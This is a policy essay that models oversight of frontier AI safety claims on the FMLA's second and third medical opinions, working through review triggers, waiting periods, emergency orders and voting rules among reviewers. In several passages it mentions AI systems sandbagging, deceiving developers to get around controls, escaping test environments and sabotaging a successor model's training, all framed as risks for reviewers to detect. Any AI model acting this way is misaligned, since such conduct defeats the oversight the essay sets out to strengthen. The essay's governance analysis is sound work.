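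Financial independence from the developer does not prevent two reviewers from running the same inadequate test. They may use the same public benchmark, harness or theory of how an attacker would proceed. Both reviews could also fail because of evaluation awareness, if the model recognized each time that it was being tested.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two types of outside assessment. In replication, the assessor repeats the developer's own tests, which can reveal scoring errors or results that depend on tiny changes in wording. This is the better way to check whether the developer reported its results correctly. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses different methods and is more likely to find a danger that the developer's tests couldn't detect, so this type comes closer to the independent second test in the calculation.

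OpenAI's request that evaluators use Codex as a baseline is sensible if they then try other setups. If every evaluator used only Codex, all their evaluations would share its weaknesses.

The 10% and 30% figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for frontier models. Password-locked models offer a way to estimate the second rate. A government could hide dangerous abilities, or harmless substitutes for them, in some models but not others, and ask several evaluators to identify which models had them. The results would show how often each evaluator missed a hidden ability, how often it raised a false alarm and whether different evaluators missed the same models. They would still reveal little about dangers that nobody had thought to hide in the test models.

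### Licensed doctors and unsettled methods

An employer that orders a second opinion can choose a doctor from an established profession. Doctors have passed examinations and worked under supervision, and they can lose their licenses for serious misconduct. For many conditions, they also share written criteria, such as the blood sugar level at which a patient has diabetes. These criteria settle a diagnosis more often than they settle whether the patient can work, and competent doctors often disagree about whether a patient can work.

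Konrad and colleagues use surgeons to explain what such a system achieves. A hospital can let a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. It relies on evidence that she is competent in a defined role, monitoring of her results, her liability for malpractice and a procedure for stopping her if necessary. Konrad and colleagues argue that society could approve AI systems in a similar way without first understanding everything that happens inside them.

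AI evaluators don't yet have an established profession like medicine. The Frontier Model Forum says that qualification and accreditation for evaluators are at an early stage, and that still few experts combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) also calls standardized training and accreditation for AI auditors "nascent".

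Kim and colleagues built a prototype toolkit that trained reviewers might use: a list of interview questions for everyone involved in an AI system, a rubric for scoring the system's development and results, and a report template. They tried the toolkit on a company's system for tagging documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were encouraging, but neither system is much like a frontier model, and good answers to interview questions wouldn't reveal a hidden ability to design a weapon.

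California's register of AI auditors will help customers and regulators identify auditors, but it can't supply a method where experts haven't agreed on one. A licensing exam for capability testers would have a similar problem, because a correct answer about harnesses or budgets could be out of date within a year.

Some of the tests have already become too easy. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks in its set of short hacking exercises. The tests could therefore show that the models were very capable, but not the limits of their ability. Doctors don't have this problem with a thermometer, because the range of patients' temperatures doesn't rise from year to year.

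Standardization also has a drawback that is more serious in AI than in medicine. Assessments of disability become more consistent when doctors use a standard instrument, and a standard harness would make AI evaluators' results more consistent too. But if the harness lacked an important tool, the evaluators would all agree on the wrong answer, as in the last row of the two-test table. OpenAI recommends fixed setups for comparing models but warns that they can understate what a model can do.

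A better standard might specify what evaluators report and when they may stop testing, but let them choose their methods. OpenAI wants reports to state the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems such as sandbagging and shortcuts. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the point at which giving a model more compute no longer lets it complete new tasks. Testers could use that point as something like a diagnostic criterion. But a model that has leveled off in one harness may improve again in another, so the criterion would show that a tester had used enough compute, not that the tester had chosen the right setup.

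### Approving a use instead of a model

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should approve specific uses of a model rather than the model in general, mainly because AI ability is uneven, even across tasks that look alike. They cite a field experiment in which AI made consultants faster and better at many tasks. On one complex problem, however, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. A model that summarizes medical notes well may therefore do badly at diagnosis. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

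Under this proposal, an identifiable organization responsible for each use would have to define that use, arrange for independent checks, monitor the results, accept responsibility for harm, let affected people appeal and specify when it would withdraw the system. In high-stakes work, failing any one condition would block approval, however well the system did on the others. Many existing medical products might not meet this standard. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

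They also respond to the objection that general-purpose models can't be approved one use at a time, arguing that training a model for many purposes doesn't entitle anyone to use it for all of them. If a model is free to download, they assign the duties to whoever builds it into important work, such as a bank that uses it to decide on loans. If nobody can reliably check a use, they say the model could still advise the person making the decision but shouldn't make it alone.

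Under the FMLA, the second doctor judges whether an employee is fit for one job. A back injury that rules out loading trucks might not rule out answering telephones. Narrow questions like this are easier to answer, and a hospital or bank that adopts an AI system can ask them too.

But the approach works poorly for misuse. A hospital might show that a model is safe for summarizing patient records, while a criminal uses the same model to attack the hospital's network. The criminal won't apply for approval, and no deployer will be monitoring the results. Konrad and colleagues concentrate on health care, credit, employment and criminal justice, where someone identifiable usually makes the decision. Frontier developers' most serious safety claims concern people who would hide what they were doing, so someone still has to review the model before the developer releases it widely.

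AI safety claims could have some of the same precision. A developer could specify the version of the model, its safeguards, who can use it and what resources they are likely to have. It might claim, for example, that for the next six months an amateur with the public version and $10,000 of computing would get no serious help in making a toxin. A reviewer would know from a claim this specific what to test and when to test it again.

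## Starting a review, waiting for it and settling disagreement

If a safety claim is precise, a reviewer knows what to test. A law also has to establish when someone can demand the test, whether the developer may release the model before the result arrives, and whose opinion is final if reviewers disagree. Under the FMLA, an employer can require a second opinion if it has reason to doubt the worker's medical certification, the worker can take leave while waiting, and a third doctor's opinion binds both sides if the first two disagree.

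### Review on doubt or review as routine

An employer can see much of what might make it doubt a worker's medical certification, such as which days the worker misses and which doctor signed the form. The public sees much less of an AI developer, which may use a new model internally for months before outsiders can try it. If a review could start only when an outsider had reason to doubt a safety claim, many false claims would go unreviewed.

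To see how many, take the earlier example of 1,000 new models, 100 of them dangerous, and a review that catches 70% of the dangerous ones. Suppose outsiders notice something suspicious about 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Reviews | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only on doubt | 85 | 28 | 72 |
| Review every model | 1,000 | 70 | 30 |

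Reviewing claims only when there is reason to doubt them takes about three reviews to catch each dangerous model, while routine review takes about fourteen. An employer can accept missing most of the bad claims because a few undeserved leaves won't ruin the business. But for models that could contribute to a catastrophe, routine review is probably worth the extra reviews. Only a handful of companies train such models, so the real number of reviews would be far below 1,000 a year.

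A fixed schedule also has a weakness, since a problem that appears the week after a review may wait months for the next one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would address this by combining both approaches. A very large developer's IVO would report at least every six months, and would also have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists this July version as pending in committee.

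The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could demand another assessment at any time, for example to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", which is the bill's closest equivalent to a second opinion. But the Under Secretary would only have to consider the assessment necessary for one of the purposes in the bill, an even looser standard than reason to doubt. An employer is less likely to act on a weak suspicion because it has to pay for the second doctor. The Under Secretary could order the developer to obtain the assessment, so cost would do less to discourage unnecessary ones.

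The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat assessment. If the original IVO did it, that would be more like asking the first doctor to look again. The power also covers only very large developers. After a worrying incident at a smaller frontier company, the government could order the company to stop using its model, but this part of the bill would not let it order an outside assessment first.

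### Reasons to doubt a safety claim

A serious incident is the most obvious reason for doubt. The July bill lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

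The LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* points out that only the second requires any harm. The post, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, the government would hear about many near misses, which can expose a false safety claim before anyone is harmed.

An incident casts more doubt on some claims than on others. If a developer claims that a model can't escape its test environment and the model escapes, the claim is wrong. The theft of a model's weights wouldn't show that the model can design a toxin, but it would undermine a claim that safeguards make the model safe, because the thief could remove the safeguards.

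The developer usually learns of an incident first. Under the bill, it would have to report the incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. These reports would be confidential, and the Under Secretary's annual summaries for Congress and the president would combine incidents and leave out names. The public would therefore have to rely on the Under Secretary to act on its behalf.

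Whistleblowers can reveal problems that never become incidents. An employee might know that the company's testers stopped after a few attempts or left out an unfavorable result. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report incidents confidentially, but poor testing isn't one of the four kinds of incident. The Under Secretary would also have to review developers' reports but not the public's. None of the bill's nine sections protects employees from retaliation for reporting a problem.

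An outside test that contradicts a developer's safety claim may be the clearest reason to doubt it. If a researcher gets a model to do something its developer said it couldn't, others can repeat the test to check the result. A failed attempt to get the model to do it is not a reason for doubt.

A law could require the Under Secretary to answer any complaint that includes a repeatable test or internal documents by either ordering a review or explaining in writing why not. The evidence requirement would discourage rivals and campaign groups from demanding a review of every release. It should not apply to the Under Secretary's own inquiries, because the strongest evidence may be in records that only the government can demand.

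### Model updates and the bar on second opinions

An employer can't get a second opinion on a recertification until the next leave year. This spares workers with long illnesses from repeated examinations, and a condition such as a bad back is unlikely to change completely before then.

A developer can change a model every few weeks. If AI law copied the FMLA's bar on second opinions at recertification, a developer could submit a model with modest capabilities for outside review and then make it much more capable through updates that only its own staff checked.

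Reviewing every small fix would be wasteful, so the July bill makes a "substantial modification" one of the grounds for an extra assessment. The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature. It doesn't mention further training that makes the model more capable, but a separate clause requires the IVO to report if new capabilities or material changes have invalidated its earlier conclusion.

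The Under Secretary would write the criteria for a substantial modification, and the choice of baseline would matter. Suppose a review is due when a model becomes 20% more capable on some agreed measure, and each monthly update adds 5%. If the developer compares each update with the one before, no update triggers a review, although the model is about 80% more capable after a year (1.05¹²). If the developer compares each update with the last version that outsiders reviewed, the fourth update triggers a review.

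A favorable review should also expire after a fixed time, because cheaper computing and better tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The FMLA's annual certification is a reasonable precedent, although a year may be too long for AI.

### Why the worker doesn't have to wait

A worker can take leave while the second and third opinions are pending, probably because wrongly refusing leave usually does more harm than wrongly granting it. A sick worker who is refused leave may have to choose between treatment and a job. A worker who turns out not to qualify has taken at most twelve weeks off in a year, usually without pay, and the employer can stop counting the time as FMLA leave after receiving the opinions.

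Provisional leave can make sense even when the employer's doubts are reasonable. Suppose a wrongly granted leave costs the employer $4,000 in overtime and a wrongly refused one costs the worker $30,000 in lost wages and medical bills. If there is an 80% chance that the claim is bad, granting the leave has an expected cost of $3,200 (80% of $4,000), while refusing it has an expected cost of $6,000 (20% of $30,000).

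The same reasoning can give the opposite answer for an AI model. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and waiting two months for a review would cost society $2 billion in lost benefits. The expected damage is $10 billion. A review that caught 70% of dangerous models would prevent $7 billion of that, so the wait would be worth it.

But if the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it once it starts causing damage. Suppose withdrawing it would prevent 90% of the damage. The expected damage then falls to $1 billion, of which a review before release would prevent $700 million. That is less than the $2 billion cost of waiting, so the developer should release the model while the review continues.

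These figures are invented, but the comparison explains why publishing a model's weights needs a stricter rule. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back, whatever a later review finds, so a provisional right to publish them would in practice be permanent. The developer could instead offer access through its own servers during the review and publish the weights afterwards.

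Withdrawing a model helps only if someone notices the problem in time. A company can shut off an AI agent that is attacking a network, but shutting off a model doesn't remove what a user has already learned about producing a toxin. For the most serious biological risks, developers should probably wait for the review before releasing even a model that stays on their own servers.

A limited release is a useful form of provisional status. Customers get some of the benefit, the developer learns how people use the model, and fewer people could misuse it if the safety claim proves wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to limit access. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De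 Facto Licensing System*.

### Approval, emergency orders and waiting periods

Current proposals differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Rule | While nobody has decided | Length of the wait or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FMLA second and third opinions | Worker can take leave | No fixed limit |
| MONITOR Act | Developer can't release an advanced model | Until the government approves |
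| FRONTIER Act emergency orders (July version) | Developer can use and release the model | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Dario Amodei's proposal | Developer can't use a much stronger model to help build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |

The MONITOR Act would reverse the FMLA's rule by making the developer wait even if nobody doubted its claim. This protects the public when a danger would be irreversible, but it gives the government very little reason to answer quickly, while the developer has a strong interest in a quick answer. A deadline for the government would reduce that problem, but if missing it meant automatic approval, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind.

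The FRONTIER Act is closer to the FMLA. A developer could keep using its model unless the Secretary of Commerce stopped it with an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would have no deadline for deciding how to respond.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too imminent. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, or only particular users and purposes. It would generally also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

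After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and would bear the burden of justifying it. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, leaving five days to replace it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts.

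Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. But these penalties couldn't recover weights that thousands of people had already downloaded. The order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so it wouldn't cover everyone who had a copy.

The bill also leaves a gap when an IVO finds that a model's risks outweigh its benefits but that no catastrophe is imminent. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it planned to do, and the IVO would have seven more to judge whether the plan was adequate. The bill sets penalties for failing to respond but none specifically for rejecting the advice, although the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favor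 of an earlier draft, describes a stronger remedy, in which a state or federal attorney general could go to court if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release.

A separate House bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the sponsors presented the bill in July after a cyber incident involving an OpenAI model. Like an emergency order, this power would be useful mainly for models that someone can still shut down.

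*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concerns a different decision. It proposes a legal waiting period before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build that model's successor. This use could be unsafe even if release to customers were relatively safe, because a model that sabotaged its successor's training might pass on its faults. Outsiders also can't see internal research, so they would have little chance to raise doubts about it.

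Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days for its own models. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Two weeks may be enough to repeat a few important tests, but it is too short for most of the outside work now under way. Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI would fit into Amodei's 60 to 90 days, but Apollo Research's, which takes four months, would not. Those assessments examine a company's practices as well as its models, so a review of one claim might be faster.

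### The case against delay

Delay also harms people. A model that finds security flaws can help a hospital repair its network before criminals attack it, and a model that speeds up drug research can save patients. The harm from delaying such models is harder to see than an accident, so officials who fear blame may give it too little weight. A 60-day wait also matters more to a company that builds a major new model every four months than to one that builds one every two years.

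Banning any release before review would also deprive reviewers of evidence from public use. Weeks of such use made METR more confident in its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6. A limited release to trusted partners would preserve some of that evidence, although they are unlikely to misuse a model in all the ways that criminals would.

Opponents also argue that if American companies wait, Chinese ones will catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American development would slow China as well. Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train their own models on (distillation), and weaker models and algorithms to steal. This reply works well for companies that depend heavily on American work, but less well for progress that Chinese developers make independently. Lifland and colleagues, who want to slow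 AI development to reduce the risk of human extinction, call their proposals tentative.

Their argument also applies better to slowing development than to only delaying release. If an American company kept improving its models privately while it waited for approval, Chinese companies would have less to distill but could still steal the improvements.

Officials could also abuse the power to delay models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank often critical of President Trump, gives the example of an administration that secretly lets only one political party use a new model before an election. An official could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access, ten days after an executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new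 models. The think tank accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate, but it wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule such decisions.

The July FRONTIER Act addresses several of these concerns. Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions. Federal officials, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only if that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency powers. But a developer generally couldn't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. Until then, for up to 45 days, the developer's main remedy would be a hearing before the Secretary who issued the order or an officer the Secretary chose.

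Compulsory waiting has little political support so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But Anthropic's own delay shows that a developer can slow down without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

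### Two votes out of three

Once a worker has a certification, the FMLA procedure works like a majority vote among three doctors. If the second doctor agrees with the first, a third opinion couldn't change the result, so nobody has to pay for one. If they disagree, the third doctor decides.

Suppose three outside reviewers test an AI model. Each has a 30% chance of missing a danger and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, and their mistakes are independent. The majority misses a dangerous model if two or all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 0.7%.

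The government could instead act if any reviewer reported a danger. A dangerous model would then pass only if all three reviewers missed the danger, which has a 2.7% chance (0.3³). But the chance of at least one reviewer wrongly flagging a safe model is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule for acting | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
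|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reports danger | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| At least two of three report danger | 22 of 100 | 7 of 900 |
| Any one of three reports danger | 3 of 100 | 128 of 900 |

Acting on any positive finding catches about 19 more dangerous models than a majority vote does, but delays about 122 more safe ones. It is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model is at least six or seven times as harmful as delaying a safe one, which is very likely for a model that could help cause a catastrophe. If only 1% of models were dangerous, releasing one would have to be about 71 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, which is still plausible for the gravest risks but not for minor ones.

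Majority voting looks even worse if the developer gets one of the three votes. A dispute over a safety claim starts only after the developer has called the model safe, just as an FMLA dispute starts only after the worker's doctor has supported the leave. Both outside reviewers would then have to find the danger to outvote the developer. Each finds it 70% of the time, so they would stop a dangerous model only 49% of the time. A law that copied the FMLA sequence exactly would therefore let through more dangerous models than a law that made a single outside reviewer's finding final.

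The calculation also treats every opinion as equally informative. In a capability test, one genuine success is stronger evidence than several failures, so two reviewers who failed to get a model to break into a network shouldn't outvote one who succeeded. The third reviewer should try to reproduce the success and check that the reviewer who reported it didn't misread the result or leave the answer where the model could find it.

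Suppose this check catches 80% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real dangers. A rule of acting on any finding the check doesn't dismiss would then miss 7.6% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 2.9% of safe ones. This seems the best of the rules for dangerous capabilities, provided someone can do the check quickly and safely.

Some safety claims can't be settled by such a clear demonstration. Reviewers may disagree about whether a model is likely to sabotage research, or whether a company's monitoring would catch it. In these cases a third expert's judgment is more useful and a majority vote is easier to defend, although no voting rule helps much if all the reviewers tend to miss the same things.

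### A third reviewer both sides could accept

The third doctor has authority partly because the worker and the employer both approved the choice. An AI developer and the government would need a reviewer who had no stake in the answer and was paid on terms that neither side set alone.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary would issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. If the Secretary doubted a developer's claim, asking CAISI to settle the matter would be like letting the employer's staff doctor give the third opinion. CAISI could reasonably be the second reviewer, but to be the third, it would need a director the Secretary couldn't dismiss over a finding and a budget the Secretary didn't control.

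The UK AI Security Institute is outside the American government and has tested many frontier models, so it might suit a dispute about hacking or loss of control. It would be a harder choice for a dispute about nuclear weapons, because the relevant evidence could be secret. A developer might also not want a foreign government to examine its most valuable model, and an American law couldn't oblige the institute to take the work.

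Private evaluators such as METR could also serve, but the few qualified ones often depend on developers for access. A temporary panel of individual experts is another option. The July FRONTIER Act already provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, but only to advise the Under Secretary on IVO licenses. Congress could let similar panels settle technical disputes and give them a secure government laboratory to work in. Panel members would need protection from dismissal and should have no recent financial ties to the developer or its competitors.

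The two sides could choose a reviewer from a public list that neither controlled. If the list had five qualified reviewers in the relevant specialty, each side could strike two, and the remaining one would do the review. If it had only three, each side could strike one. Neither side would have to prove that the other had rejected a candidate in bad faith, which is the kind of question that courts have to settle in FMLA disputes.

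The third reviewer's decision should bind both sides only on factual questions, such as whether the public version of a model could give an amateur serious help in making a toxin. The FMLA's third doctor likewise settles only the medical question. Elected officials, or people answerable to them, should decide how much risk the public has to bear.

The July FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of this third opinion. A developer could challenge a final emergency order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., but the court could overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that standard, the judge would decide whether the Secretary acted reasonably, without having to decide which technical expert was right. A binding technical finding before the court case could settle the experts' disagreement and leave the legal questions to the judge.

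### What happens if one side stalls

Under the FMLA, a side that obstructs the choice of a third doctor has to accept the other side's opinion. This rule is easy to apply to AI developers. A developer that refused to choose a reviewer, withheld the model or hid relevant records would have to accept the unfavorable outside finding, so it could no longer gain by delaying.

The default is harder to apply to the government. An employer that stalls mostly harms itself, but if the government stalled and the developer's claim were accepted as a result, the public would bear the risk. A better rule would appoint the next available reviewer from the list without waiting for the government to agree. If the government then failed to provide its evidence, the reviewer could decide without it.

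But government delay shouldn't keep a restriction in place indefinitely. For a model on the developer's own servers, the restriction could lapse after a fixed period unless the government made a new written finding, as orders under the FRONTIER Act would. For weights the developer wanted to publish, the restriction could continue until the third reviewer finished, but a court could order the government to cooperate and make it pay for any delay it caused.

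The law would also need a deadline for the third opinion, which the FMLA lacks. Reproducing one successful hacking attempt might take days, while judging whether a model would sabotage research could take months, so the reviewer could set the timetable at the start, within a legal maximum, and publish the reason for any extension. The binding finding should apply to that version of the model and its stated safeguards until an agreed expiry date, a substantial modification or significant new evidence. Otherwise, a developer could cite an old favorable finding to defend a much more capable model, or a government could cite an old unfavorable one to block a model that the developer had since made safe.
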